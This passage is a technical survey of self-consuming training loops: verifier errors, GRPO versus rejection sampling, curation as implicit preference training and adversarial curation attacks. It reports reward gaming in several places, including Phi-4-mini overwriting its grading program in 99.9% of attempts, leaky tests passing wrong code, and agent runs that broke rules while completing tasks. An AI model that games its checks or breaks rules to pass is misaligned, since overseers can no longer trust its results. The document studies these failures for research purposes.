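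Discarding a sample wastes whatever was right about it. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, study a loop that repairs its samples instead. Their correction function moves the model's output towards the distribution it should have:

$$\pi_\gamma p_\theta(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)+\gamma\,p_{\theta^\star}(x)}{1+\gamma}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the current model's distribution, $p_{\theta^\star}$ is the distribution of the best model of its type, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction. With $\gamma=0$ the synthetic data is uncorrected, and with $\gamma=1$ half of it effectively comes from the best model.

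Each round trains on the original $n$ real samples plus $\lambda n$ corrected synthetic ones. Let $c$ be $\lambda$ multiplied by a factor of at least 1, which depends on how well the best model fits the data and how smooth the training problem is. If the first model is close enough to the best one, the bound on its distance from the best parameters shrinks every round by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c},$$

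until only sampling and training error remain. With $c=0.4$ and no correction, the factor is 0.67, and ten rounds leave 1.7% of the starting distance. With $\gamma=1$ it is 0.33, and ten rounds leave about 0.002%. With $c=0.6$ the uncorrected factor is 1.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing, while the corrected one is 0.75 and the loop stays stable.

Gillman and colleagues prove that any amount of correction lowers the upper bound on the error, which is weaker than their conclusion that it gives a better model. The idealised correction also assumes access to the distribution that training is meant to find, and, as they note, adding fresh human data is a special case of it. So the theorem mostly restates, in a precise form, that good outside information stabilises a training loop. The practical question is whether a developer can build a correction close to the idealised one.

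Gillman and colleagues' main attempt uses human motion. A diffusion model receives a description, such as "get down on all fours and crawl across the floor", and generates a sequence of skeleton poses. The model doesn't enforce physics, so feet slide, float or sink into the ground. To repair a sequence, the researchers had a simulated body imitate it as closely as it could in a physics simulator, then trained the model on the movement the body made.

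They ran 50 rounds with three versions of the loop: real data only, real data plus raw synthetic data, and real data plus repaired synthetic data. With just 64 real movements and an equal number of synthetic ones, the raw version produced steadily less realistic movements, which never matched their descriptions any better. The repaired version stayed stable. With 2,794 real movements and a quarter as many synthetic ones, the raw version deteriorated less but was still worse and more erratic.

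After many rounds, the repaired version was competitive with training on real data alone. That makes repaired data safe to include, which matters if synthetic data will get in anyway, but the result gives little reason to generate such data. The theorem also doesn't cover the run with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, because it requires $c<1$. Gillman and colleagues offer that run as support for a conjecture that the theorem's conditions can be relaxed.

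The simulator checks only whether a movement is physically possible. A flawless waving motion would pass even if the description asked for a crawl. The simulated body also couldn't handle objects, so the researchers removed all movements involving chairs before they started. A developer who used this correction on a wider set of movements would turn sitting down into a different movement.

When a checker rejects code or a proof, its error messages can guide the repair. *Compile to Compress* (2026) has a prover revise its last failed proof until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out, then trains the prover on the successful revisions. It repeats this because a prover that has learned to fix its old mistakes starts making different ones. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write programs and their specifications, obtained 2,740 repair examples this way and 1,112 examples of writing from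 scratch. It turned another 2,800 examples into single pieces of reasoning, each running from the first attempt through the feedback to the repair.

### Rewarding passes

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses failed samples too. In its most common form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and each answer's weight in training depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of its group:

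$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, using the same 100 generated counting problems, the same check and the same 19,200 sampled answers. Rejection sampling used the best of nine training configurations, while GRPO used a single untuned one. The scores are for 300 new problems of the same kind, with the model always choosing the most likely next token.

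| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Rejection sampling | 69.6% |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 78.8% |
| GRPO, reward for stating any answer | 63.7% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% |

Most of GRPO's gain came from the hardest third of the problems, where it went from 29% to 58% and rejection sampling didn't improve. One reason is that Chaudhry drew the rejection samples only once, from the untrained model. In a variant run on a subset of the problems, resampling from the newest model over three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the two methods. The rest of the gap may come from GRPO's use of failures or from its drawing new samples at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry didn't test these two explanations separately, and the experiment covers one synthetic task and one model.

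### When a test passes wrong answers

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, and a test passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones pass. About 31% of the answers the developer keeps are therefore wrong, even though the test rejects 95% of wrong answers. With the same test, that share would be about 5% if half the model's answers were right, and about 83% if only 1% were right.

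More attempts per problem make it more likely that a wrong answer passes the check. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem at all, and each wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of passing. At least one will pass 56% of the time with 16 attempts and 96% of the time with 64. Lin and colleagues could safely make 16 attempts per statement because Lean practically never accepts an invalid proof. A developer who has weak tests and samples until something passes will end up training the model on many wrong solutions to the hardest problems.

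The error rate in the next round depends on why the wrong answers passed. If they passed by chance, repeating the test removes most of them. A model that reproduces the kept data exactly is right 69% of the time, and after the same test 98% of the remaining answers are right. But unit tests produce the same result on the same program every time. If the 45 wrong programs passed because no test covers negative numbers, for example, the next model's copies of them will pass too, and the share of wrong programs will stay at 31% however often the developer repeats the filter.

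*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects measured error rates for such checks, many of them above 5%. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 19 to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that still passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure is a worst case, since the attacker was searching for such patches. Adding tests does not always help, because tests written by language models to close such gaps were faulty 62% of the time and rejected the correct patch.

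Checkers that use answer keys are more likely to reject right answers than to accept wrong ones. For mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers reject 7 to 14% of right answers on average, and 42 to 65% in general science. They often reject answers because of notation, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Filtering this way discards good data and favours answers in formats the checker can read. In one experiment with a checker that rejected English answers, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

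Reinforcement learning copes well with errors that occur at random. If a check passes wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and fails right ones at rate $\rho^-$, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

In the example above, $J$ is 0.95, so learning slows only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% with clean rewards. This tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

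When a check makes the same errors repeatedly, the outcome depends on whether the model can learn to trigger them. On a set of Python exercises, leaky tests, which pass some wrong code, raised the training reward by more than 8 points while accuracy on other problems barely moved. The wrong passes didn't multiply over 800 steps. By contrast, when a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that graded it, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Developers can reduce the leaks with modest effort. In the Python study, checking 16 samples per task was enough to predict which tests would pass wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem.

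### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a perfect answer key can't check how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options, reasoning correctly on 20% of them and guessing on the rest. Its guesses are right a quarter of the time, so 40% of its answers pass, and half of the reasoning the developer keeps had nothing to do with the answer.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short at different points. It tests whether the reasoning is verifiable by asking another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to secure either property, and adds both to the reward directly. Outcome checks have a similar gap when models carry out tasks. In *Policy-Verified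 Self-Training* (2026), which covers banking, travel and office work, 71 of 570 runs selected for completing the task had broken a rule on the way, so filtering only for success would have left those violations in the training data.

Proof checkers close this gap because they check the reasoning itself, but they can't establish whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lin and colleagues first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, but one turned out to be a mistranslation, and the count fell to seven. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) found the same weakness in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. If the specification is too weak or gives away the solution, the verifier can correctly approve code without showing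 that the intended problem was solved. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore used to score the specifications, and the poor ones were dropped. Lin and colleagues also used a language model to compare their translations with the originals. So even the strictest pipelines have a step that depends on a model's judgement, and their errors are likely to occur there.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

If a model attempts each problem 192 times, a problem it solves 90% of the time yields about 173 correct answers, and one it solves 5% of the time yields about ten. In Chaudhry's experiment, hard problems made up 34 of the 100 training prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 samples that rejection sampling kept.

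The usual remedy is to cap the number of samples kept per problem. Lin and colleagues kept one proof per statement, and *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data, keeps at most two runs per question. Another option is to filter the prompts. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps only those with at least two successes and two failures among the model's attempts. Chaudhry tried a looser rule, requiring at least one success and one failure in eight attempts, and rejection sampling did 2.7 points worse. That difference is close to the measurement noise, but a plausible reason for it is that the rule removed 20 of the 34 hard prompts, some of which the model could have solved in 192 attempts.

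Filtering out failures may matter more when the tasks are hard. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained models on another model's work at a computer terminal, with and without the runs that had failed their checks. On the easier set, the two scored about the same (56.4 and 56.0). On the harder set, models trained on the filtered half of the data scored 55.4, and those trained on all of it scored 53.2. Every score appears to have an error margin of two to three points, so this evidence is only suggestive.

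### More reliable, but at the same problems?

A cap cannot help with problems the model never solves, and repeated selection may create more of them. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ on a single attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. For example, a model that solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 27.5% and a pass@64 of 98%. If training raises the first chance to 95% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 47.5% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

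Yue and colleagues reported a milder form of this pattern in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often improves pass@1 but fails to raise pass@k at large $k$, and sometimes lowers it. On this view, training makes the model better at choosing among solutions it could already find. Later results mostly agree. Within 64 attempts, Chaudhry's untrained model solved 98% of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. When Lin and colleagues applied GRPO to their finished prover, its score rose by 3 points at 32 attempts but by only 0.4 at 3,200. The prover also used the Lean command "try", which carries on whether or not a step works, more than three times as often as before.

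Neither result is conclusive. Chaudhry's untrained model left only two problems unsolved, so that test could hardly have shown an expansion. A large $k$ also inflates the untrained model's score when answers are checked against a key, because 64 guesses at a multiple-choice question will almost certainly include the right one. Guessing can't explain the result in Lean, however, because a correct answer there doesn't count without a valid proof.

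*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts the finding for standard training but disputes that it is a limit of the method. It argues that problems with no correct attempts provide no signal, so the developer has to add outside structure, such as a curriculum, before rewards can extend what the model can do. The rejection-sampling stage of *Goedel-Prover* offers some support. Its model beat the DeepSeek prover by 7.6 points at 32 attempts and by 7.8 at 3,200, and a real expansion would produce a lasting lead like this. That stage kept adding new problems and gave every solved one equal weight, whereas GRPO went on rewarding the same successes. The two provers had different training data, which could also explain the gap, but the comparison suggests that narrowing depends on how the developer uses the check.

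Losing rare successes matters more in a self-training loop than to someone who asks a question once and cares about pass@1. The loop learns from those successes, and if they disappear, later rounds have nothing new to select.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

A rising score doesn't prove that the check taught the model anything. The best-known demonstration is *Spurious Rewards* (2025). By Gupta and Joshi's account, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones on MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the effect largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

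Random rewards favour right and wrong answers equally ($J=0$), so the gain must have another source. The original explanation is clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, and one of this model's tendencies, reasoning in a style that resembles computer code, happens to work well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how concentrated the model's output is, without the model learning from the rewards.

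Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Another suggested explanation is that stronger models benefit from random rewards because more of their answers are right, so the rewards land on right answers more often. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one slightly further along in its original training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes still differed, so the quality of the rewarded answers cannot be the whole explanation, and something already in the model must also matter.

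Chaudhry's random-reward run lost almost 20 points. This fits the contamination account, because a program had generated the problems and the model could not have memorised them. The result isn't evidence against the clipping account, because Chaudhry made only one update per batch of answers, which leaves clipping almost nothing to limit. The run that rewarded any stated answer may be the more useful control. It lowered the main score, but when the model sampled its answers at random instead of taking the likeliest token, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, apparently because the model had learned to finish with a readable answer. A developer who measured only sampled accuracy could have mistaken that gain for better reasoning.

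These controls are still uncommon, and most of the evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen. In the studies that trained Qwen2.5-Math and tested it on MATH-500, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the check.

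## What a loop maximises when samples are chosen by reward

A unit test or an answer key passes or fails each sample on its own. People often compare samples instead. The image generator Midjourney shows four images for each prompt, and users pick the one they want at higher resolution. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects the picked images, so a model trained on it learns only from those. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when each version of a model trains on the samples people picked from the previous version's output.

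### Choosing one output from several

In their account of curation, the model generates $K$ outputs independently and a user keeps one. The reward $r(x)$ measures how much users like output $x$, and the probability that they keep candidate $x_k$ is

$$P(\text{keep } x_k)=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}} .$$

With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of paired comparisons. An output whose reward is 0.5 higher than the other's is chosen 62% of the time.

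The next model learns the distribution of the winners. If $p_t$ is the current model's distribution, then

$$p_{t+1}(x)=K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Bigl(1+\sum_{j=2}^{K}e^{\,r(x_j)-r(x)}\Bigr)^{-1}\right],$$

where the average, taken over the other $K-1$ candidates, is the probability that $x$ wins. When $K$ is large, the sum is close to $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$ over the model's output, divided by $e^{r(x)}$. The two factors of $K$ cancel, which leaves

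$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} .$$

Each round therefore multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the results to add up to 1. The multipliers compound, so after $t$ rounds $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$.

Suppose a model draws sunsets and harbours equally often, and the reward for sunsets is 0.5 higher. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a sunset by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. The table shows the share of sunsets for this case and for fewer candidates.

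| Candidates per choice | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 78% | 93% |
| 4 | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| Very many | 62% | 92% | 99.3% |

A slight preference can nearly eliminate a kind of picture. A user who saw one picture of each kind would still choose the harbour 38% of the time, but after ten rounds with many candidates, harbours make up only 0.7% of the output. With $K$ candidates, an output's probability can grow at most $K$-fold in a round, so offering fewer candidates slows the loss but doesn't change the end point.

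### Preference training that nobody set up

The usual way to fit a model to people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad\text{with solution}\quad \pi(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

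Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution has the same form as the distribution after $t$ rounds of curation, with $\beta=1/t$. So ten rounds of choosing among many candidates are equivalent to preference training with a penalty strength of 0.1.

In ordinary preference training, the developer sets $\beta$ to keep the model close to its starting point. In the loop, the penalty weakens automatically every round. The developer also doesn't need to know the reward or keep the rejected outputs. Someone who trains on images that users have picked and shared is doing preference training with those users' preferences, intentionally or not. Ferbach and colleagues point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of human ratings used to create a popular collection of "aesthetic" web images. According to its documentation, the raters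 were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

The equivalence assumes many candidates, unlimited data and a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected samples. Real training also has the sampling noise and systematic errors of any other loop.

### Reward rises until the outputs tie

With many candidates, the reweighting rule gives the expected value of $e^{r}$ after the next round exactly:

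$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} .$$

The gain is proportional to the variance, because users can raise the average only when some candidates are better than others. For any $K$ of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]/e^{r_*}$, where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first model can reach. The average keeps rising while the variance is above zero, but it cannot pass its maximum. In the long run, the expected reward therefore reaches the maximum and its variance falls to zero.

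The loop converges to the first model's distribution, restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Convergence in this strong sense requires the first model to give those outputs a positive probability. The loop adds no outputs that the first model could not already produce. If users like red and blue cars equally and more than anything else, both remain, in the same ratio as in the first model.

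The loop moves towards these outputs, as it moves towards the knowledge centre when the verifier is biased, but it can take a long time to reach them. If two kinds of output start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.01, the higher-reward kind would take about 460 rounds to reach a 99% share. The result is most worrying for differences that seem small to a single user but are large enough to add up over the number of rounds run.

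### Rewarding confidence skews the classes

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training images. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and simulated users kept 2,500 of them. A separate image classifier with 92% accuracy supplied the rewards.

In the first test, the reward was five times the probability the classifier gave to "airplane". The average reward rose every round, and the output collapsed to airplanes, as the theory predicts.

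In the second test, the reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence, defined as the highest probability it assigned to any class. An image recognised with 95% confidence therefore beat one recognised with 85% confidence in about 82% of paired choices. The class proportions became more uneven as training went on, even though the reward did not specify a class. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so selecting for confidence also favours those classes. The effect was similar in three independent runs.

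Precision, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, increased, so someone judging the images individually could have concluded that the loop was working well. But FID, which also reflects variety, got much worse, and Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the uneven classes.

The third test kept the confidence reward but trained on a mix of two-thirds real images and one-third generated images selected by reward. The class proportions stayed roughly even, and the reward rose, then levelled off.

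### How far real data limits the drift

Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of curated to real data, so that curated samples make up a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of each training set. Starting from the real distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, each round gives

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{data}}(x)+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x),$$

where $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which curation changes the probability of $x$. This factor can never exceed $K$. If no output is currently more than $M$ times as common as in the real data, then after the next round the limit is at most

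$$\frac{1+\lambda K M}{1+\lambda}.$$

The value $M=1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$ reproduces itself under this rule, so a loop that starts below it stays below it. Taking the logarithm gives Ferbach and colleagues' bound on the drift:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})\le-\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr).$$

The bound holds only if $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, which means curated samples must make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. With four candidates, as in Midjourney, that is less than a quarter. At a share of 10%, no output can become more than 1.5 times as common as in the real data. At 20%, the limit is 4 times.

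A loop above this threshold doesn't necessarily collapse. If a third of the data is curated, the other two thirds are real, so an ideal model must produce every kind of output with at least two thirds of its real frequency, whatever the value of $K$. In the third CIFAR-10 test, each class would therefore keep a share of at least 6.7%, while a single favoured class could reach 40%. The observed proportions were much more even. Ferbach and colleagues don't give $K$ for the test, but the drift bound covers its mixture only if $K=2$.

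In the example of sunsets and harbours, suppose real pictures are evenly divided between the two and users choose among many candidates. If curated pictures make up one third of the training data, sunsets settle at 56% instead of taking over. At one half they settle at 61%, and at nine tenths they settle at 88%. The real data acts like a penalty that no longer weakens with each round. But it doesn't return the model to the real distribution, because even a model that matched the real data would move towards the users' preferences in the next round.

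### Two curators in sequence

Companies also select data, and their preferences may differ from those of their users. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner selects training data and the public then selects among the new model's outputs, for example by sharing them. The original data gradually becomes a negligible part of the pool.

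When the owner and the public have the same favourites, variety disappears faster. If both give sunsets 0.5 more reward and both selections feed the next training set, each round has twice the effect, so sunsets reach 99.3% after five rounds instead of ten. When the favourites only partly overlap, only the shared ones remain.

The result for owners and publics with no favourites in common is less convincing. Falahati and colleagues conclude that the owner determines which outputs survive and the public can only choose among those. But they assume that the next model copies the owner's selection exactly, while the public's selection enters a pool that they treat as still matching the model. If both selections shaped the training data, each round would multiply an output's probability by $e^{r_O}$ and by $e^{r_P}$, where $r_O$ and $r_P$ are the owner's and the public's rewards. With many candidates,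 the order of the two selections would make no difference. The loop would then favour the output with the highest sum of the two rewards, which might be neither side's favourite.

They also prove that when the favourites differ, no such loop can preserve each side's distinctive favourites, give both sides equal influence, and end at the same place whatever the first model was. Their other theorems show that the loop always loses at least one side's distinctive favourites. Giving up equal influence or independence from the first model would therefore not preserve both sides' favourites, although they present the result as a choice about which of the three to give up.

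### Careless and hostile users

Different tastes are easier to preserve when each output needs the approval of only one person. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a mixed population in which a fraction $\phi$ of the choices follow another reward $\tilde r$. With many candidates, the reweighting rule becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right].$$

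If 80% of users prefer sunsets by 0.5 and 20% prefer harbours by 2, sunsets settle at about 62% rather than taking over. Harbours survive because the minority's strong preference raises their share whenever they become rare. If that minority preferred harbours by only 0.5, harbours would disappear.

For the majority's reward, the expected change in one round is

$$(1-\phi)\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]} .$$

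Users who click at random contribute zero covariance, so they slow the improvement without reversing it. Users help if their tastes are positively correlated with the majority's. If the correlation is negative, the second term can outweigh the first, and the model can move away from what most users want.

Wei and Zhang design an attack that exploits this weakness. A company collects preferences from its own users, who resemble a rival's users, and trains a reward model on those preferences. It then calculates which preference labels to reverse to make the covariance as negative as possible, with a penalty for departing so far from normal choices that the rival would notice. Finally, it pays users to make the altered choices on the rival's platform.

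The researchers tested the attack on a diffusion model for CIFAR-10, which generated 50,000 images each round and trained on a selected 25,000. The simulated users had a fixed ranking of the ten classes, with rewards from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. With honest choices, the model produced more and more airplanes. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels at random, the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs. When the attack chose which 20% to reverse, the reward fell steadily and the model came to produce mainly horses, ships and trucks, the three least popular classes.

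After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest choices and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the different versions of the attack. A model that produced all ten classes equally would score 5.5, so one round of the attack did little more than cancel the honest users' influence, and the serious damage came from repeating it. Simply reversing the pairs with the largest difference in reward lowered the score about as much as the method that computed gradients.

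Real data offered only partial protection, because adding it moved the class proportions back towards those of the real images but not towards what users preferred. This is a successful defence if the developer wants to reproduce the real distribution, but the attack still works if the developer relies on user choices to improve the model. Removing unusual choices is risky too, because some may be the real preferences of a minority. Image quality didn't deteriorate noticeably, so inspecting the images would give little warning.

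The experiment gives the attacker an advantage by assuming that they know what share of their choices will reach the rival's training data. The fixed ranking of classes is also much simpler than real taste.

### When users' preferences follow the model

So far, users have wanted the same things in every round. But people may come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift people's opinions on the topic they are writing about. In their model, a list of features $\varphi(x)$ describes each output, and a vector $w_t$ describes how much users currently value each feature. The reward is $\tau\langle w_t,\varphi(x)\rangle$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply users distinguish between outputs. After each round, preferences move towards the average features of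 the new model's output:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[\varphi(x)] .$$

Here $\beta$ is the speed at which preferences adapt, not the penalty in preference training.

Suppose users start indifferent between sunsets and harbours, and the first model happens to draw 51% sunsets. With fixed preferences and no sampling noise, the share would stay at 51%. If preferences adapt, with $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=5$ and many candidates, the share of sunsets is 54% after five rounds, 83% after ten and 97% after twelve. Users come to strongly prefer sunsets only because sunsets were slightly more common at the start.

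Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. They prove that without real data, any output whose features differ from those of every other output can become the only one left if both the model and the users start close enough to it.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10 provides less support for this than it appears to. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images and trained on 5,000 selected from them. When users initially valued only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%, and when they initially valued only cats, cats came to dominate. But fixed preferences would have led to the same outcome. A better test of the feedback would start with users who were nearly indifferent, as in the example above.

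Real data can remove the dependence on the starting point. According to their theorem, the model and its users always reach the same final state if the curated share $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

This strict condition limits curated data to less than 0.3% of the training set when $\tau=1$, and to about one sample in ten billion when $\tau=5$, the value used in the experiment. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these constants describe the worst case, and a much larger share of curated data worked in practice. With 90% real data, the class proportions stayed nearly even from both starting points. The simple floor explains most of this result, because 90% real data keeps every class between 9% and 19% whatever users prefer.

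The paper is more useful on which real data to add. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the output, even if users never chose them. They assumed that images of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much to collect as images of airplanes or automobiles. For each possible share of curated data, a linear program finds the cheapest set of real images that guarantees the four minimums without relying on the curated data.

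| Real data | Curated share | Cost per round | Shares of the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| All classes equally | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Chosen by the program | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The chosen mixture met all four minimums for a third less than the even mixture that also met them, by spending almost the entire real-data budget on the four protected classes. A developer using this method must know in advance which kinds of output need protection, because the program protects only the kinds listed.

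### When models train on each other's output

Model output also ends up in the training data of other models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on real data, curated data and output from both models. It measures a model's alignment by its average reward from its own users. More curation for that reward raises alignment in a single loop but can lower it when there are two models.

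They prove that if both models use enough real data, the pair settles at a stable point. They then calculate how this point moves when one model trains on slightly more curated data. Curation first pushes that model in some direction. The change affects the other model's output, which affects the first model's next training set, and so on. If $a$ is the initial push, $g$ the direction that improves alignment, and $S$ a matrix that adds up all these later effects, then the change in alignment is proportional to

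$$\langle g,\;S a\rangle .$$

Without interaction, a push in roughly the right direction helps. With interaction, $S$ can turn a helpful push into a harmful one.

In their example, a caption model and an image model learn from each other, and curation that points in a helpful direction has an effect of −0.5. But with the numbers they chose, the loop never reaches the stable point, because part of any deviation grows by a factor of about 1.64 with each pass through both models.

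The reversal is still possible in a loop that does settle. Suppose captions have two qualities, accuracy $u$, which users reward, and detail $v$, which they ignore. Each round, curation adds 1 to accuracy and subtracts 1 from detail, while the image model carries some of both back into the next captions:

$$u_{t+1}=0.4\,v_t+1,\qquad v_{t+1}=0.4\,u_t+0.7\,v_t-1 .$$

Accuracy starts at zero and rises to 1 in the first round. But the loss of detail makes the images worse, and these images make later captions less accurate. Accuracy is almost back to zero by round seven, falls below zero in round eight, and settles at about −0.71. Someone who tested after only one or two rounds would have recommended more curation.

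Zhang and colleagues also experimented with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool colours. Each model trained on 8,000 images a round, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's training set, which raised its curated share from 50% to 60%, and continued training until both models stopped changing, after about 54 rounds.

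They repeated this while varying how much data the models exchanged. When at most 30% of the warm model's synthetic data came from the cool model, extra curation improved the warm model's alignment. In a setting where the cool model supplied a larger share, the extra curation worsened it. When both models depended heavily on each other, both had low rewards and extra curation made little difference.

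This reversal probably has a simpler cause than the one in the caption example. Zhang and colleagues explain that as exchange increases, the curated data starts to push the warm model in the wrong direction, because the two groups of users want opposite things. The additional images also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%. The experiment shows that a developer can't assume data is helpful just because people selected it. It is weaker evidence that well-chosen data becomes harmful through feedback.

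One test used two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data from the other's task. Their rewards barely changed on their own tasks but improved on the other task's texts. Whether one model's curation affects another therefore also depends on how similar their tasks are, and an evaluation limited to each model's own task can miss the change.

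## Faults in the reward signal itself

In the theory of curation, the reward is whatever users want. A reward model only estimates this, based on a limited number of judgements. Selecting samples by their estimated reward and training on them raises that estimate, in part by favouring samples that the reward model overrates.

### From comparisons to a score

To train a reward model, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the better one. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, training minimises the average of

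$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

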